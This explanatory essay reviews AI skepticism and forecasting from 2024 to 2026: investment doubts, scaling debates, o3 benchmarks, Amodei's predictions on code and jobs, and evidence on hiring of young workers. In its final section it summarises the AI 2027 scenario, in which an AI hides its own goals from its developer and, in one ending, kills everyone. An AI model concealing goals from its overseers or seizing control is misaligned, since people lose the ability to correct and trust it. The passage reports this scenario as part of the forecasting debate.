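Investors had a more immediate worry about whether spending on AI would pay off. On June 25, 2024, Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), a report subtitled "too much spend, too little benefit?", noted that technology companies and others were about to spend over $1 trillion on data centers, chips and power, with little to show for it so far beyond reports that programmers were working more efficiently. Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that the early internet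 had been a cheap replacement for expensive things, which let Amazon undercut bookshops from the start, whereas AI was an expensive way to replace cheap labor. His own team had found that AI could update the figures in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. He doubted that the cost would fall as far as enthusiasts expected, because Nvidia had so little competition in chips.

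The report also contained the opposite view. Joseph Briggs, co-author of the 2023 estimate about 300 million jobs, expected AI to raise American productivity by 9% in ten years and eventually to automate 25% of work tasks. Acemoglu's figure for tasks was 4.6%, which accounts for most of the gap between their forecasts. Two other Goldman analysts thought the spending would pay off. Readers could easily miss these views. 404 Media's *Goldman Sachs* carried the headline "AI Is Overhyped, Wildly Expensive, and Unreliable", as though that were the bank's conclusion. In *Pop Culture*, Zitron (2024), a publicist and critic of the industry who had been predicting the end of a bubble since March, called the report some of the most damning writing on generative AI he had ever seen.

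In *AI's $600B Question*, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated how much revenue AI would have to bring in each year to justify the spending on it. He began with Nvidia's expected sales of AI chips, about $150 billion a year by late 2024. He doubled this to cover the other costs of a data center, such as energy and buildings. He then doubled the resulting $300 billion to $600 billion, because the companies that rent the computers and sell services to customers need a margin of about 50%. The same calculation had produced $200 billion in September 2023. Even after generous guesses at what the big technology companies might earn from AI, he found a shortfall of $500 billion, up from $125 billion in the earlier estimate. OpenAI, which had by far the best-known product, was taking in about $3.4 billion a year.

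Buteau points out in *Lessons from David Cahn* that the $600 billion is what one year's chips would have to earn over their whole working life. It becomes an annual requirement only if companies keep buying at that rate every year, and they planned to buy even more. Cahn thought AI could change the world while many investors lost money on it, as happened with railways. Of the five claims a skeptic may deny, Cahn and Covello were disputing the fourth, that the work is worth more than it costs. Better evidence on that claim came with the companies' accounts in 2026.

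### The reports of November 2024

By autumn the doubts had spread to the technology itself. On November 9 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and that some employees found it no more reliable than its predecessor at certain tasks, including programming. Four days later Bloomberg reported that Orion had missed OpenAI's own expectations, that a new version of Google's Gemini was also falling short, and that Anthropic had delayed its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus. The reports cited a shortage of new, high-quality text as one cause. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training, the initial training on text, had leveled off.

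Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on social media that "there is no wall". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that he expected scaling to continue, but that nobody could be certain. Satya Nadella of Microsoft acknowledged the debate and said a second kind of scaling had appeared. Sundar Pichai of Google said the easy gains were gone and further progress would be harder.

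Marcus, who had argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, said the reports confirmed it. He claimed that Nadella and Pichai had come to agree with him, although neither had said that progress was about to stop. The reports were accurate. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, with Altman warning that it would not top the benchmarks, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. But many commentators generalized from the one way of improving models that the sources had described to all of them.

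### o1 and o3

OpenAI had already shown another way to improve models two months before the reports, when it released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. The model writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI trained it on problems whose answers a computer could check, and reinforced the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers. The model learned to break problems into steps, notice mistakes and try something else. Its accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more computation spent on each answer. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. It solved 93% when it could make 1,000 attempts at each problem and a scoring program picked the best.

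Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, had listed computation used while answering among the likely sources of unhobbling, and the result confirmed that point within three months.

On December 20 OpenAI announced o3, which took the method further. The most striking result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to resist memorization. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most of the puzzles are easy for people, but GPT-3 had solved none, GPT-4o 5%, and o1 at most 32%. When Chollet's organization tested o3 on unpublished puzzles, the model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

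Chollet had long argued that language models would not lead to AGI, and that year he had helped set up a prize of more than $1 million to encourage other approaches. He called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", but said it was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that on a harder version of the test, then in preparation, o3 might score below 30% while a smart person with no practice would score above 95%. He thought AGI would have arrived when people could no longer invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

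Cost was one point of dispute. The cheaper run cost roughly $20 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. The other run used 172 times as much computation, or more than $3,400 a puzzle at the same price per unit of computation, and scored 12 percentage points higher. That is about five points for each tenfold increase in spending. People who doubted that AI would be worth its price could cite this as support, at least until the price fell.

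OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the puzzles that Chollet had published for practice. Marcus and others also objected that this made it misleading to compare the model with models that had not been trained on them. The training was not cheating, because the puzzles were published for that purpose and the test puzzles use other rules. But Chollet's group had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped.

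OpenAI's other headline result was weaker evidence. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished, very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. No earlier model had solved more than 2%, and OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3. In January 2025 it came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and apologized for not being more open. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, said that about a quarter of the problems were at the level of olympiads or undergraduate courses. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. The public model was a different version that used less computation, and the problem set had changed, so the lower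 score doesn't show that the first was false, though it does show that customers couldn't get what OpenAI had announced.

The public o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI at its medium setting and about 3% on Chollet's harder version, far below the 30% he had allowed for. Later models did better. Marcus (2026) reports in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test, and 99% with different software connecting it to the puzzles.

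Progress from pre-training had slowed, but by the end of 2024 a new method offered faster gains. It worked best where a computer could check the answers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) recalls predicting in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

### Newton and Marcus on what skeptics claim

On December 5, 2024, two weeks before the o3 announcement, the technology journalist Casey Newton attacked AI skeptics as a group in Platformer. *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* divides critics of AI into those who believe it "is fake and sucks" and those who believe it is "real and dangerous". According to Newton, the first camp reasons that language models only predict and don't understand, that making them bigger has begun to bring diminishing returns, that no one may ever find a way past these limits,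 and that the industry will therefore never earn back its investment. He associated this view with Marcus.

Newton offered several pieces of evidence that AI was real. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. Technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on infrastructure the next year, and he thought investors were usually right on average, though they often make mistakes. He also listed things AI had done in 2024, from detecting tuberculosis in the sound of a patient's voice to piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. GPT-4 had also correctly answered all the prompts Marcus had published that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed. Newton wrote that skeptics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers were improving what it could do at its best.

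The spending in this list is poor evidence, because Covello and Cahn were questioning whether it was wise. The prompts are much better evidence, because they were public examples of failure that later models overcame. Marcus told Newton that models often learn the exact examples critics publish and still miss slight variations. Anyone could have checked this by writing new variations, but neither man did so in the exchange.

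Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, protesting that he held almost none of the views Newton associated with him. He wrote that AI was real and that he used speech recognition and navigation nearly every day. He thought language models were greatly overrated but already dangerous, since an unreliable system can still produce propaganda or discriminate against job applicants. He expected AGI to come, though not soon, and thought it would need new ideas, with language models as one tool among several. He would bet a lot that returns from language models were diminishing, but not "the entire species", and he thought even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason enough to prepare. He also complained that Newton's list mixed generative AI with special-purpose systems, whose successes are little evidence of whether bigger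 language models will lead to AGI.

Newton had conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but objected that his arguments were useful to people who do. The two largely agreed on the danger of AI and the need for regulation. They differed over how soon language models would stop improving, though neither gave a date.

Others thought the division into two camps was a mistake. Benjamin Riley responded with *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, which proposes at least nine groups (Willison, 2024). Simon Willison, a programmer who constantly uses language models and writes about their faults, was listed among the technical skeptics and thought the description fit.

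### The bet on the end of 2027

At the end of the month Marcus did commit to a date. His opponent was Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October after six years. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two listed ten tasks, none of them physical, and agreed that an AI able to do eight would be strong evidence of AGI.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it without inventing anything; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries with no false facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
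| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language |
| The most accomplished people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must come with little or no human involvement. For the proofs, the AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide whether each task is technically feasible by the end of 2027 with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if no company has built a system for it.

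If AI can do eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to expect to come out ahead. But both promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities, and the odds mainly serve to show publicly how confident Brundage is. Even if AI does all six tasks in the first two rows, he needs it to do two of the last four. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people together gave Marcus an 83% chance. Forecasters on the same site were far more optimistic about single tasks with two more years allowed, giving AI a 99% chance on the novel and 90% on the proofs by 2030.

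On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. The next day he wrote in his post on GPT-6 Astra that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any. Marcus is a party to the bet, and his test is stricter than the bet's, since he counted what systems had already done and the judges will consider what is feasible. That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which comes closest to meeting the task about discoveries. Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed how much Alpöge had guided the work over several months, and the bet allows little or no human involvement.

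## Spring 2025: predictions about programmers and office jobs, and what followed

In the spring of 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made two forecasts that could start to be tested much sooner than Marcus and Brundage's three-year bet. In March he said that AI would soon write 90% of code, and in May he said that it could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Both deadlines in the coding forecast have passed, but the jobs forecast runs until May 2030.

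### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made the coding forecast on March 10, 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. Its president, Michael Froman, had asked whether AI would let people do more or leave them on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

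The word "may" makes the twelve-month forecast much weaker than the other. Amodei also listed what programmers would still have to do, such as deciding what a program is for, making the main design choices, making it work with other people's code and judging whether it is secure. As long as people had to do those things, he expected AI to make them more productive. He said AI would eventually take over "all those little islands" as well, in every industry, but gave no date. Earlier in the conversation he had given a 70 or 80% chance to a broader forecast, that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job a person can do on a computer. He gave no probability for the coding forecast and didn't say whose code he meant.

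Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, said that week that AI was more likely to write 20 to 30% of code than 90%. American programmers were already near that level. Simone Daniotti and colleagues later estimated from public code on GitHub that, at the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of new Python functions in the United States and about 12% in China. For Amodei to be right about code in general, the American share would have had to triple by September.

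Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months almost certainly did not come true overall. In October 2025, a month after the six months ended, he said at a Salesforce conference that it had come true at Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, but he did not claim more than that. In February 2026, a month before his twelve-month forecast was due, Alphabet told investors that AI was writing about half of the code at Google. The same month, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was writing 90% of the code in some places, including Anthropic, and complained that people had taken him to mean that 90% of programmers would no longer be needed. By then coding agents had improved a great deal, and some programmers had stopped writing code by hand.

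Even at Anthropic, whether the forecast came true depends on which code is counted. In mid-2026 the company said AI wrote 80% of its merged code, meaning code accepted into the shared version of its software. Amodei had claimed 90% eight months earlier, when the models were weaker. He may have been counting everything AI wrote, including short programs that someone runs once and throws away. If only merged code counts, Anthropic had still not reached 90% more than a year after the forecast.

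Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a different measure. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Both can be true because if a programmer describes a change, rejects the AI's first attempt and accepts its second, AI has written every line but the change still counts towards the 88%.

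Amodei did not say whose code he meant. "The code" most naturally means code in general, and on that reading he was wrong at six months and very probably wrong at twelve. If he meant Anthropic's code, he was right or nearly right. Krishna did no better, since the share at Google had passed his range within a year.

### Lines of code and work

Amodei's forecast was about who writes the code, which is only part of a programmer's work. If programmers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI instantly does 90% of that writing, they save 36% of their time. They then work about 1.6 times as fast (1 divided by 0.64), rather than ten times as fast, as the 90% might suggest. Checking the AI's code also takes time, which is one reason experienced programmers were sometimes slower with AI than without it, as METR found in 2025.

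The volume of code is a poor measure too, partly because a longer program does not necessarily do proportionately more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. If AI wrote 80% of it, the engineer wrote the other 20%, which is 1.6 times the engineer's whole daily output in 2024. It seems unlikely that people typed more code once they had agents to do it for them. Probably the two figures cover different code, or the company credits some of the AI's work to people.

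### Half of entry-level office jobs

The jobs forecast appeared on May 28, 2025 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which was based on an interview with Amodei in his San Francisco office. The article says AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". These are the reporters' words, and it isn't clear whether the one to five years applies to the job losses or only to unemployment. The closest quote from Amodei himself describes a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

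Axios also described how firms might cut jobs by first no longer creating new positions, then not replacing people who left, and finally giving the work of existing staff to AI agents. According to Anthropic's research, people were mainly using its models at the time for help with their jobs. Amodei expected that in "as little as a couple of years or less", use would shift toward having the models do the whole job.

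An unemployment rate of 10% would be exceptionally high for the United States. The country has about 170 million workers, so a rise from just over 4% to 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. Before the 2020 pandemic, the rate last reached 10% in October 2009.

Other executives disagreed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Paris in June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the company had seen no evidence that employers were replacing entry-level staff on such a scale. Two days after the interview, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) noted that some companies that had bet on AI were already backtracking. But Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, went further than Amodei that summer and said AI would replace half of *all* white-collar workers in the country.

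*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites three studies from 2025 that found no widespread fall in employment in AI-exposed jobs. Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the paper, also wrote one of those studies. The first version of *Canaries*, from August 2025, became the best-known evidence for Amodei's view.

### Evidence from payrolls and hiring

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to track full-time employment by age in a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT came out. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such fall. They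 called this early evidence "consistent with the hypothesis" that AI was beginning to affect entry-level workers in particular. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, wrote that he was thinking about changing his mind on the question again.

In November 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the figure to 16%, and in August 2026 to 19%. The second increase is partly due to a change of method. The earlier figures came from a statistical model that allowed for how each firm was doing overall. The new one simply compares two groups of young workers between November 2022 and June 2026. Employment fell 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew 10% in the less exposed jobs. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the more exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. Nearly half of that gap comes from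 growth in the less exposed jobs. By the same measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals. Workers leave the age group when they turn 26, so a firm can end up with fewer of them without firing anyone. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Total employment in the firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

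The 2026 version also makes a more cautious claim about the cause. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they are describing patterns, not estimating AI's effect. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

A French study, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), found a similar pattern in hiring. It combined official records of when permanent contracts began and ended with a survey of how firms used AI. The French magazine Le Monde Informatique, in *IA générative*, put the fall in hiring in exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Young people in these occupations also left their jobs less often. Their departures fell 23%, compared with 6% in the least exposed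 occupations, so firms needed fewer replacements, and the fall in hiring does not mean that 75,000 jobs disappeared each year. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment, according to the Banque de France's summary of *Generative AI*.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, examined monthly labor force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had fallen more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in more exposed jobs.

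| Country and measure | Period | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25 | Nov. 2022 to June 2026 | down 11% | up 10% |
| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29 | Nov. 2022 to March 2026 | down 28% | down 7.5% |
| Canada: monthly hiring rate, ages 15–29 | 2022 to 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% (down 6%) | 4.0% to 3.3% (down 18%) |

The three rows measure different things, so the sizes of the gaps are not comparable, but the Canadian gap runs in the opposite direction from the other two. Canada's age group includes teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants, which may explain some of the difference. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that since 2019 unemployed people had found it increasingly hard to get work in highly exposed occupations, while people who already held such jobs were no more likely than others to lose or leave them.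 That is closer to the American and French pattern, although the period since 2019 also includes the pandemic.

### Other reasons for weak hiring of the young

When business slows, firms usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and young people suffer most because so many of them are looking for a first job. Almost anything that discourages hiring will therefore produce an employment gap between young and experienced workers. According to Fortune (2026), critics of the "Canaries" paper pushed back immediately, and several rival explanations have been under discussion since.

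One alternative explanation is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Higher rates hurt some industries more than others, and those industries may happen to employ many exposed workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they account for this, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked.

Another explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic. In Canada the monthly hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% in 2022 to 1.9% in 2026. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Statistics Canada study, pointed out that the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so employers may have been correcting for a hiring spree rather than responding to AI. Mehdi also mentioned American tariffs and swings in immigration.

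Education is harder to separate from AI. Exposed jobs tend to need more schooling, and the American gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be good at exactly what people learn from textbooks, in which case education is what makes workers vulnerable to AI, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

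The most serious challenge to the claim that AI reduced junior hiring is that remote work may explain much of the decline. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs that people can do from home, so an estimate based on AI exposure alone may include the effect of remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analyzed AI and remote work separately, high exposure to each was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

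A plausible reason is that beginners learn from the people around them, and employers who can't easily train them at a distance may prefer experienced staff. The timing also fits. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* stresses that the relative fall in junior hiring started in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. AI can't have caused the early part of the fall, though it could have added to it later.

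Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since used Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work and report that the gap they originally found persists. They measure the number of young employees, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hiring, so neither result rules out the other. Data on which firms adopted AI, when, and for what would help, but early adopters are unusual in other ways, which would still complicate comparisons.

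Employers' announcements are also inconclusive. Axios had listed job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and the security company CrowdStrike as signs that the predicted losses were beginning, and CrowdStrike did cite AI. But firms cut jobs for many reasons, and cuts at three companies are weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

### What is still open

The window for the jobs forecast opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so the forecast had not come true by its earliest date. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within the next year. He explained that AI is good at some parts of each job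 and bad at others, and that Claude did not handle every task of any occupation in the government's database. He agreed that hiring of young people had softened in jobs exposed to AI.

Amodei's general answer to evidence of this kind, given in an interview published by The Singju Post in mid-2025, is that something that doubles every six months looks only a sixteenth of the way there two years before it happens. This argument is hard to refute when applied to unemployment. If AI adds 5.8 percentage points by May 2030, bringing the rate to 10%, and its effect doubles every six months until then, it would have added about 0.02 points by June 2026, too little for any survey to detect. But the doubling is an assumption. Hiring, dismissing and reorganizing people depend on budgets, contracts and managers' habits, and nobody has shown that these change at the pace of AI models. The national figures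 so far are what one would expect whether Amodei is right about 2030 or completely wrong.

Amodei's own account has shifted. In May 2026, on stage with Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. Whether they keep their jobs then depends on how much more work their customers buy. If legal work costs a tenth as much, clients must buy ten times as much of it to keep the same number of lawyers employed, and if they buy only five times as much, half of the lawyers are no longer needed. Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that total coal use rose as steam engines used coal more efficiently. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unusual ways. A month later he was again warning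 of lasting job losses and calling for wage insurance and a basic income.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2026 that the "jobs apocalypse" he had predicted for entry-level work probably wouldn't happen, according to UNLEASH (2026), a publication for personnel managers.

### Whether the warnings were marketing

Amodei told Axios that critics responded to his warnings with "We don't believe you. You're just hyping it up", and that they should ask themselves what would follow if the warnings were right. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a chief executive who says that software will replace half of a firm's junior staff is also telling other chief executives how much they could save by buying it. Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code.

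Some critics suspected a self-interested motive. Huang said that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. A week later Amodei defended "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025).

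In Anthropic's defense, a firm has little to gain from frightening the public, because frightened people may demand taxes, restrictions or a halt. Amodei himself suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the money AI companies earn from their models, which the government would redistribute. He said this was "obviously" against his economic interest, but it is weak evidence of sincerity, since 3% is small and Congress was nowhere near passing such a tax. The behavior of other companies is more informative. OpenAI and Nvidia would have profited from the same sales pitch, yet OpenAI's Lightcap and Nvidia's Huang rejected it, so they evidently didn't think alarm was good for business. Farley sells cars and had no AI model to promote. The quarrel with Sacks also put Anthropic at odds with a government it wanted as a customer.

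McCrory's essay weakens the simple version of the charge that the warnings were marketing, because a company that wanted to advertise mass replacement would be unlikely to let its head of economics publish data against it. A critic could answer that by 2026 reassurance had become the better advertisement. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) offers two explanations for Amodei's softer tone that May: new evidence had changed his mind, or the earlier warnings had become a political liability while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon. But if both alarm and reassurance count as marketing, the charge fits anything Amodei might say, and it doesn't help judge whether unemployment will reach 10% by 2030.

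## The AI 2027 scenario, its critics and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group in California, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, a fictional company's AI systems take over the company's research and, by the end of 2027, far surpass people at every kind of intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style.

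Kokotajlo's record helped to attract readers. In a five-year forecast published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he foresaw training runs costing $100 million, models that reason step by step, and American limits on chip exports to China. Alexander admits in *Introducing AI 2027*, his Astral Codex Ten post announcing the scenario, that Kokotajlo dated the export limits almost two years too late and expected a rise in AI propaganda that never came. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks.

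### From automated coding to automated research

In the scenario, AI agents in 2025 bungle everyday errands, but coding agents sometimes save programmers days of work. The fictional company, OpenBrain, focuses on models that help with its own research. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI companies into a single project. By the end of that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

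Events in the scenario speed up in 2027. The last column of this table compares OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (its discovery of better ways to train models) with what the company would achieve without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solves well-defined coding problems fast, but needs careful management | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best engineers | 3x |
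| March 2027 | Does all the coding in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers | 4x |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, with a few people still adding ideas | 10x |
| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any person | 50x |

AI 2027 calls the system of March 2027 a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. This only quadruples the rate of algorithmic progress, because progress also depends on choosing which experiments to run and on having computers to run them. But OpenBrain uses these copies to build training exercises in choosing experiments. The next model is better at it, so research accelerates again.

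In the scenario, better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, whose growth the AI doesn't speed up. So when algorithmic progress runs at ten times its normal speed, overall progress runs at about five times. AI 2027 dates each later milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it on their own, then shortening that time to allow for the AI's help. At a constant tenfold speed-up, a step that would take people five years takes six months.

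By September 2027 the leading model has its own goals and hides them from the company. A memo about this leaks to the press, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control. The authors considered the chapters on 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest because those chapters mostly extended existing trends. They thought the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

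### Why the title says 2027

None of the authors' medians was 2027, the year in the title. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the technical appendix on dates, gave estimates for when a superhuman coder would arrive. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. For AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander and other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

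Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's pace had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him that a system could do well on benchmarks and still be some way from doing the real job. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year and, as Astral Codex Ten put it, "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly.

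In June 2025, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* described the AI 2027 scenario as a prediction that AI agents would beat people at virtually every task within two years.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, the month the scenario appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that change would be much slower. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and used "normal" to mean that AI, though important, would change the economy gradually and that people would stay in charge of it.

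In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages, each with its own pace. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Narayanan's slides on the paper give large language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation. In diffusion, the third stage, people and organizations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. This can be slow. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expected similar delays wherever mistakes are costly, because institutions and regulators change slowly. They also argued that benchmarks and exams measure only the progress of methods, so a model can pass the bar exam without being much use to a law firm.

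"AI as Normal Technology" mainly predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. It also predicted, more narrowly, that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It gave no deadline for either of these narrower predictions, and the one about persuasion is hard to judge because people disagree about what is in someone's interest.

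The two texts conflict less than they seem to about the wider economy, at least before 2027. In the scenario, the American military adopts AI slowly because of its purchasing rules. The acceleration happens inside one company, whose researchers build the tools and use them the same day without needing anyone's permission. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not prevent that. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rules out the scenario only if research itself also has a speed limit. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disputed both claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that advanced AI would spread quickly once it existed and that AI progress has no strict speed limits.

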